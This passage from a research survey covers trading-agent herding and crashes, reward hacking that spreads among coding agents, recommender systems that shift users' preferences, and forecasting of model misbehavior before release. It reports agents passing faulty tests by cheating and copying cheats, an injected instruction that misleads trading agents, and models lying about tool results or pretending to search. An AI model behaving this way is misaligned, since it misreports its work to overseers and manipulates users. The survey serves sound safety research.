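Paper trading can rule out price feedback. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents with simulated money for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents used four families of models, with five groups of ten in each family. One group in each family was isolated, while the other four could read one another's posts or notes. All 50 agents that used Opus 5.5 bought stock in the chipmaker TSM, including the ten that couldn't communicate. Five of those ten bought it in the same second.

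Communication seems to have made the agents' holdings even more alike. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, agents in the isolated DeepSeek group held 14% of their money in common on average, compared with 30% to 40% in the DeepSeek groups that communicated. There was only one group of each kind, so chance events early in a group's history could explain part of the difference.

A more controlled comparison used the order in which agents started each morning, which determined whether they could see a colleague's latest post. Seeing the post made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to repeat a phrase from it. The estimated effect on buying or selling the same stock that morning was 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. The researchers also traced trading rules that spread through groups over one to four days, too slowly for this comparison to detect.

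Running several separate worlds gives a clearer test of feedback. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 that nobody had heard before. For each of 13 models, they ran one world in which agents couldn't see others' choices and 16 in which they saw how many recommendations each song had so far. If early choices influence later ones, different songs should win in different worlds, whereas shared taste alone would make the same songs win in every world.

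For all 13 models, results varied much more between worlds when agents could see the counts. Models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from their independent choices. This is consistent with the finding that more capable models are more alike, because models can ignore other agents' choices and still arrive at the same answer.

The company could test DX Terminal Pro in the same way, by running several separate contests with the same tokens and settings. If FEET took off every time, the model's preferences would be the likely cause, but if a different token took off each time, feedback would be more likely. The company could also hide recent volume and momentum from a random half of the vaults. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied standard measures of market herding to live trading by agents.

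### When more agents help a market

In a simulation, researchers can choose how many agents take part, but they also have to choose how prices respond. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses the rule

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N}$$

Here $\text{net}_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, $N$ is the number of traders, and $\delta$ sets how strongly orders move the price. Because the formula divides by $N$, the price rises as much when ten traders each buy 10 shares as when a thousand do. The study can therefore show what happens when language models make up a larger fraction of traders, but not what happens when the total number of traders grows.

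A larger share of agents kept the price closer to the asset's true value because the agents had good information. Each agent saw an estimate of that value, which the researchers moved from \$100 to \$120 and then to \$90, so the agents' similar orders all pushed the price toward the true value.

The researchers then added eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. As the share of language-model traders rose, the price now moved further from the true value. With only language models trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The test is severe because every agent saw the misleading comments in every round, and the comments included an instruction to trade on the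 lower value. But it shows that the agents' similarity can help or harm a market, depending on whether the information they share is true.

### When more agents deepen a crash

Wang and Saxena varied the number of agents. They first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. After a fake headline about a fraud investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna chose to sell in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose to sell every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. The researchers then simulated up to 800 agents that followed these measured decisions.

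In their market, each share sold lowers the price by \$0.0004, and up to five times as much when prices are volatile. Value traders, who know the asset is worth \$100, buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price falls below that. If one agent sells its 300 shares in a calm market, the price drops by 12 cents and the value traders undo half of the drop in about 20 seconds, so a test of a single agent would reveal no problem.

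With 400 agents, about 373 see the headline. If all of them sell within their four-minute decision cycle, they sell about 467 shares per second. At that steady rate, the price has to fall by $467/80 \approx \$5.80$ before the value traders buy as fast as the agents sell. The average fall in the simulation was larger, about 9.6%, because agents sell in large blocks and volatility makes each sale move the price more. With DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

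The agents could also worsen a crash they did not start. Without any agents in the market, a large sale by another trader lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sold after large falls when its position was already losing money. Luna never sold because of price changes alone, so its agents did not deepen the fall. Measuring single agents was enough to find this difference, but finding its effect on the price required a model of the market.

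The results depend on the assumptions about the market to different degrees. The table shows how often the headline caused a fall of at least 5%, and how far the price fell in the crash that began elsewhere, all with DeepSeek's decisions:

| Assumption | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | Other crash, no agents | Other crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
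| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| Double the price impact | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 19.4% |
| Impact doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The number of agents needed for a headline crash clearly depends on the assumed price impact. That assumption also affects how much 400 agents deepen the other crash, but not whether they deepen it. The value traders matter even more because, with steady selling, their buying determines where the price stops falling, while price impact mainly determines how quickly it falls.

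Both simulations also make the price change at each moment proportional to the net order. Under the square-root law, by contrast, the impact of a single large order grows with the square root of its size. If the impact of a crowd's combined order also grew more slowly than the order itself, it would take more agents to cause a crash.

The two studies reach different conclusions about participation partly because their agents had different information. In the market where agents helped, they saw an estimate of the true value. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices, their own position and sometimes a headline, so they couldn't tell when a falling stock had become cheap.

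### Which safeguards worked

The most effective single safeguard in Wang and Saxena's simulation was a rule outside the language model that froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. With 400 agents, it reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1% and stopped the agents from deepening the other crash. It also caused false alarms, halting DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times in a calm hour.

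Requiring a second source for the headline prevented the headline crash but did not stop sales triggered by falling prices. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept the crash triggered by falling prices at 9.2%, but 6% of headline runs still crashed because agents sold before they had lost anything. When agents sold automatically after a 3% loss, each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. This safeguard fails only when many investors use it, so it looks prudent for one investor.

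The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough for that average to fall too.

Making the agents less alike gave only limited protection against a market crash. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline triggered a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Mixing the three models made almost no difference to the crash, because all three usually sold on the news.

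### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Copies can also influence one another without a market. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents' instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass a test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

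Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check had labeled each piece of code "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

As with the trading agents, a shared prompt explains some of the cheating. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the prompt saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty file and a prompt without the sentence.

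Imitation had a large effect by itself. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, a single one raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for one marked as accepted in the file.

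Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

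Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. Testing for this kind of influence may not require hundreds of copies. A single agent showed most of the effect when given a file containing an accepted cheat, but looked fairly honest when the file was empty. It is hard to know what to put in the file, though, because other agents may leave behind something that no tester thought of.

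## Recommender systems and the users they change

A recommender system influences its own later versions, much as copies of an agent can influence one another through the work they leave behind. A *recommender system* is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. It learns from users' clicks, but users can click only on what it shows them, and what it shows them may change what they like. If a video site recommends cooking videos every evening, it records many clicks on cooking videos, the next version recommends more of them, and some viewers may become more interested in cooking.

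### Three loops

The cooking example contains three loops:

- *Selective records:* Recommendations determine which clicks the site records. Nobody clicks on a gardening video that the site never shows.
- *Retraining:* The recorded clicks train the next version, and its recommendations determine the next records.
- *Preference shift:* Exposure changes what users want, so the same person may react differently to the same video a month later.

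The most common test hides some of the recorded clicks and checks how many of them a new recommender predicts. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that more than 70% of published studies rely on historical data in this way. This is a replay test, and selective records bias it. If the old system never showed a film that many viewers would have loved, a new system gets no credit for recommending it.

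The test therefore favors recommenders that resemble the old one, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their example is MovieLens, a film site whose data many researchers use. MovieLens uses *collaborative filtering*, which recommends things that people with similar histories liked, so another collaborative filter will probably do well on its data.

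Other tests include more of the loops. An *A/B test* shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of real users.

| Test | Selective records | Retraining | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden clicks from old records | Bias the result | Left out | Left out |
| Off-policy evaluation | Corrected, within limits | Left out | Left out |
| Simulated users with fixed tastes | Included | Included if the system retrains | Left out |
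| Simulated users with changing tastes | Included | Included if the system retrains | Included as the designers imagine it |
| A/B test | Included | Partly included, since both groups' clicks may train one model | Included for as long as the test runs |

### Correcting for what the old system showed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would score from data that an older policy produced. The standard method is *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to clicks on items that the old system rarely showed:

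$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

On visit $i$, a user in situation $x_i$ saw item $a_i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The old system showed that item with probability $\pi_0$, and the new system would show it with probability $\pi$.

Suppose a site shows one video per visit. The old system showed a documentary 10% of the time and a comedy 90%, and the new system would show each 50% of the time.

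| | Documentary | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown in 1,000 visits | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Recorded clicks | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Weight of each click | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | |
| Weighted clicks | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Users clicked on 12% of visits with the old system, and the estimate for the new one is 20%. This estimate makes sense because it is halfway between the click rates for documentaries (30%) and comedies (10%).

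The estimate is right on average only if the developers know how likely the old system was to show each item. The old system must also have had some chance of showing everything the new one would, and a user's response to an item must not depend on which system is running or on what it showed earlier.

Even when these conditions hold, items the old system rarely showed make the estimate noisy. The standard error in the example is about 2.7 percentage points. If the old system had shown documentaries on only 1% of visits, each click on one would count 50 times, and the standard error would be about 8.7 points. Lists are even harder to evaluate because there are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose and order ten items out of 100, so old records contain almost none of the lists a new system would produce.

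Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2026) compared the standard method with a variant designed for lists in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*. They ranked six recommenders with each method and used Kendall's tau to measure how well each ranking agreed with a reference ranking. When the reference rewarded accuracy, agreement was 0.80 for the standard method and 1.00 for the variant. When it rewarded diversity, agreement fell to −0.40 and −0.20. Six recommenders are too few to be conclusive, but the reversal was statistically significant in a comparison of 30 versions. Clicks recorded under a system that favored popular items seem to be a poor guide to any other goal.

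Estimating a new recommender's click rate from the old system's data fails when the new system changes users' preferences. Suppose the old system showed a documentary on 10% of visits, and users clicked on 30% of documentaries and 10% of everything else, for an overall click rate of 12%. If the new system shows a documentary on 50% of visits, the estimate from the old data is 20%. But if users tire of documentaries and click on only 15% of them, the true rate is 12.5%. If they come to like them more and click on 50%, it is 30%. More data from the old system would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

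Developers could in principle weight whole histories instead of single clicks. But the chance that a user would see ten documentaries in a row was one in ten billion under the old system, compared with about one in a thousand under the new one, so even a very large site would have hardly any records of what such a user does next.

### What simulated users do

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study retraining. In one by Chaney and colleagues, users' tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each of 100 users chose one item, weighing how much they expected to like it against its place in the list. A user chose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it about 6.3 times as much.

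The researchers compared several common recommenders with an ideal one that knew the true value of every item to every user. When a recommender trained only once, similar users chose slightly more of the same items than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. The users who got the least value from their choices tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbor.

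Nobody's tastes changed in this simulation, so an increase in similar clicks on a real site is weak evidence that people have become more alike. Part of the problem may be correctable, since weighting the training data in a preliminary trial increased value to users and reduced the excess similarity.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interest in an item changes by a fixed step each time it appears. For about half the items, a click raises interest and the lack of a click lowers it. A user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time, so the rises and falls balance. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise further, which makes the next click even more likely. If such an item keeps appearing, the user's interest in it eventually grows without limit or turns into ever stronger dislike.

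A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations did so most slowly. A steady supply of new items can prevent this drift, because the system can then limit how often any one item appears.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that nothing stops a growing interest. Jiang and colleagues also treat interest in each item as independent of interest in the others. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this independence assumption is inconsistent with how collaborative filtering works.

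A newer simulation, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), started from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 customers, covering 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, it simulated the customers' purchases for 24 months, retraining the recommender every month. Each purchase followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*. Otherwise, the simulated customer chose from a mix of popular, previously bought and unfamiliar categories, using a formula based largely on popularity.

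As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly over the categories they bought, but with most recommenders, total demand became concentrated on fewer categories. Similarity between customers rose by 110% with a recommender called LightGCN and fell by 33% with another called NeuMF. NeuMF was also the best at predicting hidden purchases, so here, unlike in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the most accurate system did not narrow people's choices the most.

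Barlacchi and colleagues note that in an earlier controlled experiment on a retail site, individuals' purchases also became more varied while overall demand became more concentrated. This supports the general pattern, but the size of the effects is much less certain. The simulated customers ignore prices, have no brand loyalty and don't seek novelty. At an adoption rate of 100%, they buy whatever the system recommends, so the result depends almost entirely on the recommender.

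Real users can also leave. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who can move to a rival recommender and consider doing so when their satisfaction falls below 0.2. Leaving is a realistic response, but the researchers had to choose the threshold.

### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, one recommender always picked the items in which users' interest grew fastest. It got the most clicks in the long run and also drove interests to extremes fastest. The researchers had told it which items these were, but a system trained to maximize long-term engagement might find them by trial and error.

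Suppose a user clicks on 30% of documentaries and 20% of quizzes. The documentary rate stays the same, but every quiz the user sees raises the quiz rate by 1 percentage point, up to 60%. Over 100 visits, showing only documentaries would bring 30 clicks, and showing only quizzes would bring about 52. A system trained to get a click on the next visit shows documentaries, but one trained on the total over 100 visits can learn to show quizzes, even though nobody programmed it to change the user's tastes.

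Tests could easily miss this. Documentaries would look better in old records of people who had seen few quizzes. They would also look better in a live trial with fewer than 21 visits per user, because quizzes take 21 visits to catch up in total clicks.

A recommender system may learn to change its users even without long-term goals. Krueger and colleagues show that *meta-learning*, in which one learning process adjusts another, can reveal a hidden incentive to do so. For example, if a company keeps whichever version has the most active users a month later, it may select one that changed them, even though each version trained only on immediate clicks. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their scores by changing their users. Krueger and colleagues also built small "unit tests" to detect such behavior. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a common method for learning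 from long-term rewards, both failed some of these tests but passed with a countermeasure the researchers proposed.

A recommender may change its users without harming them. Someone who learns to love jazz through recommendations may be glad of it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore proposes comparing the shifts a recommender causes with "safe shifts". One baseline is the user's initial preferences, and another is the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The method learns from past behavior how preferences change, predicts the shifts before deployment, and penalizes a recommender for departing from the safe ones. In simulation, its estimates ranked recommenders correctly, and penalized systems stayed closer to the safe shifts. But staying close to old preferences isn't always good for a person, so someone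 still has to decide which shifts are acceptable.

It is also hard to tell whether preferences have changed at all. The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences and that the method has to assume a model of how people choose. A user who clicks on more quizzes may like them more, may have formed a habit, or may be seeing fewer alternatives. Developers could avoid this problem by predicting only behavior, but then they could not distinguish changing what people want from changing what they do.

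The most basic objection is that recommendations may influence users too little for a system to gain much by changing them. Experiments with real users are needed to test this.

### Experiments on real people's views

Most of these experiments measure political views, which are only one kind of preference and perhaps an unusually stable one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from four recommendations at a time. Some participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, while others got an even split. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either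 stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The average session lasted 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is good evidence against large immediate effects but little evidence about the effects of months of exposure. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also acknowledge in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the study, that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects.

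Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects, in standard deviations:

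| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| View that investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| All questions on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, notes in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that such effects are small by convention but emerged within seven weeks, while people have used these feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effects keep growing or soon level off. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change significantly.

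The opposite switch, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, did not significantly change political attitudes, although that group was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after it was turned off, so the accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from turning the algorithm off, but that result doesn't rule out an effect from turning it on.

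If this explanation is right, a user's behavior depends on earlier feeds as well as the present one. In the theory of performative prediction, the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives each policy a single distribution of data, so it would also need the user's history as an input. However, before the experiment, people had either chosen their feed or kept the default algorithmic one. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more open to influence for other reasons.

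Which content an algorithm promotes probably matters too. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users reported how they felt after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents than posts in chronological order did, but the study couldn't determine whether the effect lasted. Another team changed how X users felt about the other side by moving hostile political posts up or down in their feeds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that this experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects.

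All these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of a platform's users. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, which changes everyone's feed, including the control group's. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) included some feedback of this kind in experiments with hundreds of participants, whose activity continually updated the rankings.

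Researchers can also test a real recommender system with automated accounts. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with accounts that started out watching Democratic or Republican content. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found systematic differences in the partisan content the two groups received. Such an audit can show what TikTok recommends to an account with a given history, but not whether the recommendations change users' opinions, because automated accounts have none.

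None of these studies shows that a recommender gained engagement because it had changed people's tastes. X's algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions, but the extra engagement may have come from more appealing posts. A better test would give two groups different feeds for several months and then the same feed. If one group still clicked more, the earlier feed must have changed its members' tastes, their habits or the accounts they follow.

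### Predicting sales from old clicks

Companies usually want to know whether a new recommender will sell more. They can predict this quite well from old records, without a theory of people's tastes, when the alternatives are similar. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at the German online retailer OTTO. They trained a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they showed randomly chosen groups of customers about 26.5 million recommendations from five settings of the model.

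Before the trial, the researchers scored each setting on old data in two ways. *Recall* was the share of clicked products that the model had placed in its top 20. *Order density* was the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order.

| Score on old data | Live result | Change in live result per 1% increase in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Clicks per recommendation | 0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
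| Order density | Orders per click | 1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | 0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

The choice of score mattered because a setting with higher recall got more clicks, but a smaller share of them led to an order. The product of recall and order density predicted units sold, and on this site, giving up some order density for more recall sold more units.

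The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis counts each recommendation separately even though one customer may see many. More importantly, all five settings belonged to one model. A very different recommender might show products that OTTO's old system rarely showed, and the old data would then predict its results less well. Two weeks is also too short to reveal much change in customers' preferences. Wilm and Normann cite other studies in which scores on old data failed to predict live results.

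### Language models in place of users

Live trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers want to replace the people in them with language models. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a film site with posters and plot summaries, along with simulated users called A/B Agents. Each agent has a profile based on a real person's film history, a memory of its earlier choices and a fatigue score that rises with every action until the agent leaves. It sees five films at a time and can click on one, watch it and rate it.

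The researchers ran the agents on three language models and compared five recommenders. The last column shows the share of real users' hidden choices that each recommender had in its top 20:

| Recommender | Clicks, GPT-4o | Clicks, GPT-4o-mini | Clicks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hidden choices found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.3% | 8.7% | 29.1% | 0.7% |
| Most popular | 30.8% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
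| FM | 36.4% | 26.4% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| AFN | 43.0% | 28.5% | 53.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepFM | 44.5% | 28.9% | 54.2% | 4.3% |

The recommenders rank in the same order with all three language models, and that order matches the last column. But the click rates are of little use as forecasts, because DeepFM's rate ranges from 29% to 54% depending on the language model.

No real person saw these recommendations, although the paper labels its comparison data "Real-World". The hidden choices come from MovieLens, so the agents agree with the kind of replay test they are supposed to improve on, including its bias toward collaborative filtering. The comparison was also fairly easy, because almost any test would rank random recommendations last. AFN and DeepFM were hard to separate. A second measure on the same hidden choices, which gives more credit for films near the top of the list, put AFN first.

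In another check, agents clicked more when a list contained more films that the real person had chosen. This shows that they pick up something of an individual's taste, but again only from old choices. The paper's overview of nine user simulators, including A/B Agent, lists only VirtualTaobao as evaluated online.

Bonin and colleagues are more cautious about a similar method. Their language models read a user's history and choose between two lists of songs or news articles. At best, the models agreed with preferences calculated from old data in 66% of comparisons. They agreed with those preferences *less* often when the calculated difference between two lists was larger, with correlations of −0.50 to −0.69. Large differences should be easier to judge, so this result is hard to reconcile with the models being reliable judges, although Bonin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of good calibration.

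When the language models ranked six recommenders, their agreement with the reference rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.40. Off-policy evaluation's agreement varied more with the choice of goal, but was much higher when the goal was accuracy. Bonin and colleagues therefore recommend using language models only to narrow down candidates before a live trial. They ran no live trial themselves, and say that researchers still need to run one alongside a simulated one and compare the rankings.

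Even a close match in such a trial would validate the simulation only for people's early reactions. As with simulated markets, a simulation that reproduces past behavior may still respond unrealistically to something new. The fatigue score makes an A/B Agent leave the site, but the agent's taste in films stays as its profile describes it. To forecast preference shift, a simulation would need users whose tastes change with exposure at about the same rate as real people's, and researchers can measure that rate only in long experiments like the one on X.

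## Sandboxes for language-model agents

A sandbox for a language-model agent has to imitate far more than one for a simulated film viewer, which needs only a list of films and a way to click. The agent reads files, runs commands, calls web services, writes to people and sometimes works alongside other agents, and all of these can respond to what it does.

### What the sandbox has to contain

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair the program that sends its invoices. The agent's later inputs depend on:

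- *Files:* If the agent edits the program and runs it, it sees the output of the edited version.
- *Tools:* Each command returns a result, an error message or nothing at all.
- *Web services:* A payment service may refuse an invoice that the agent has already sent once.
- *Users:* The person who set the task may answer a question, change the request or lose patience.
- *Other agents:* One of them may be editing the same file.

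Developers can copy files exactly into a sandbox, and the copied programs will run there. They usually can't copy a payment service's records. To include users and other agents, they need a model of how those users and agents would react.

Even a sandbox with working tools can be too easy. Lv and colleagues used two common methods to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a sandbox where tools behaved as documented, and both versions achieved nearly perfect success. They then changed the instructions, the tools and the responses. Some tools returned an error or an empty result, and others reported that an ID was out of date and gave a new one. Both versions performed worse, though to different degrees. A larger model might cope better, but a sandbox where every call succeeds can't test this.

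### Rerunning real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids having to imitate users by borrowing their messages from real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
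4. Have a language model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehavior. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare.

Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehavior when model $X$ replies in conversations that users had with model $Y$. This rate is the forecast for $r(X)$, the rate after $X$'s release. Measuring it is a form of replay test, because the users' messages are fixed.

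The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some were disallowed content, such as hate, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample left out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

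### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI compared the simulation with the usual test, a set of difficult prompts selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where those prompts had produced no failures with any model and so couldn't show a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right about all four of the larger changes and the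 difficult prompts about two.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and real rates for 60 pairs of a behavior and a release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

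The individual forecasts show where the method helped and where it failed (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
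| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a large drop in the rate of this behavior, but the rate more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues had registered their main prediction in advance, which was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change since GPT-5.2. They scored a forecast rate $p$ by its average negative log-likelihood,

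$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of bad replies among $N$. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. A method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three ($p = 0.66$).

A few behaviors largely determined this result. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly canceled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, replaced them after improving the simulator but before looking at the real rates, and later corrected two errors that had favored the simulation. None of the three versions clearly beat the assumption of no change. The final version did beat the difficult prompts on average ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers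 don't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after they knew the results.

The simulation predicted better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most for a release. But a developer learns only after release which behaviors changed that much, and a forecast of a large change might be a simulator error, as it was for calculator hacking.

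A search for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.1's simulated replies, run after the fact, found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. No other new kind of misbehavior turned up in these releases, so nobody knows how often the search would miss one.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful simulator?

The forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old model, or because the simulator treats the new model differently from the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

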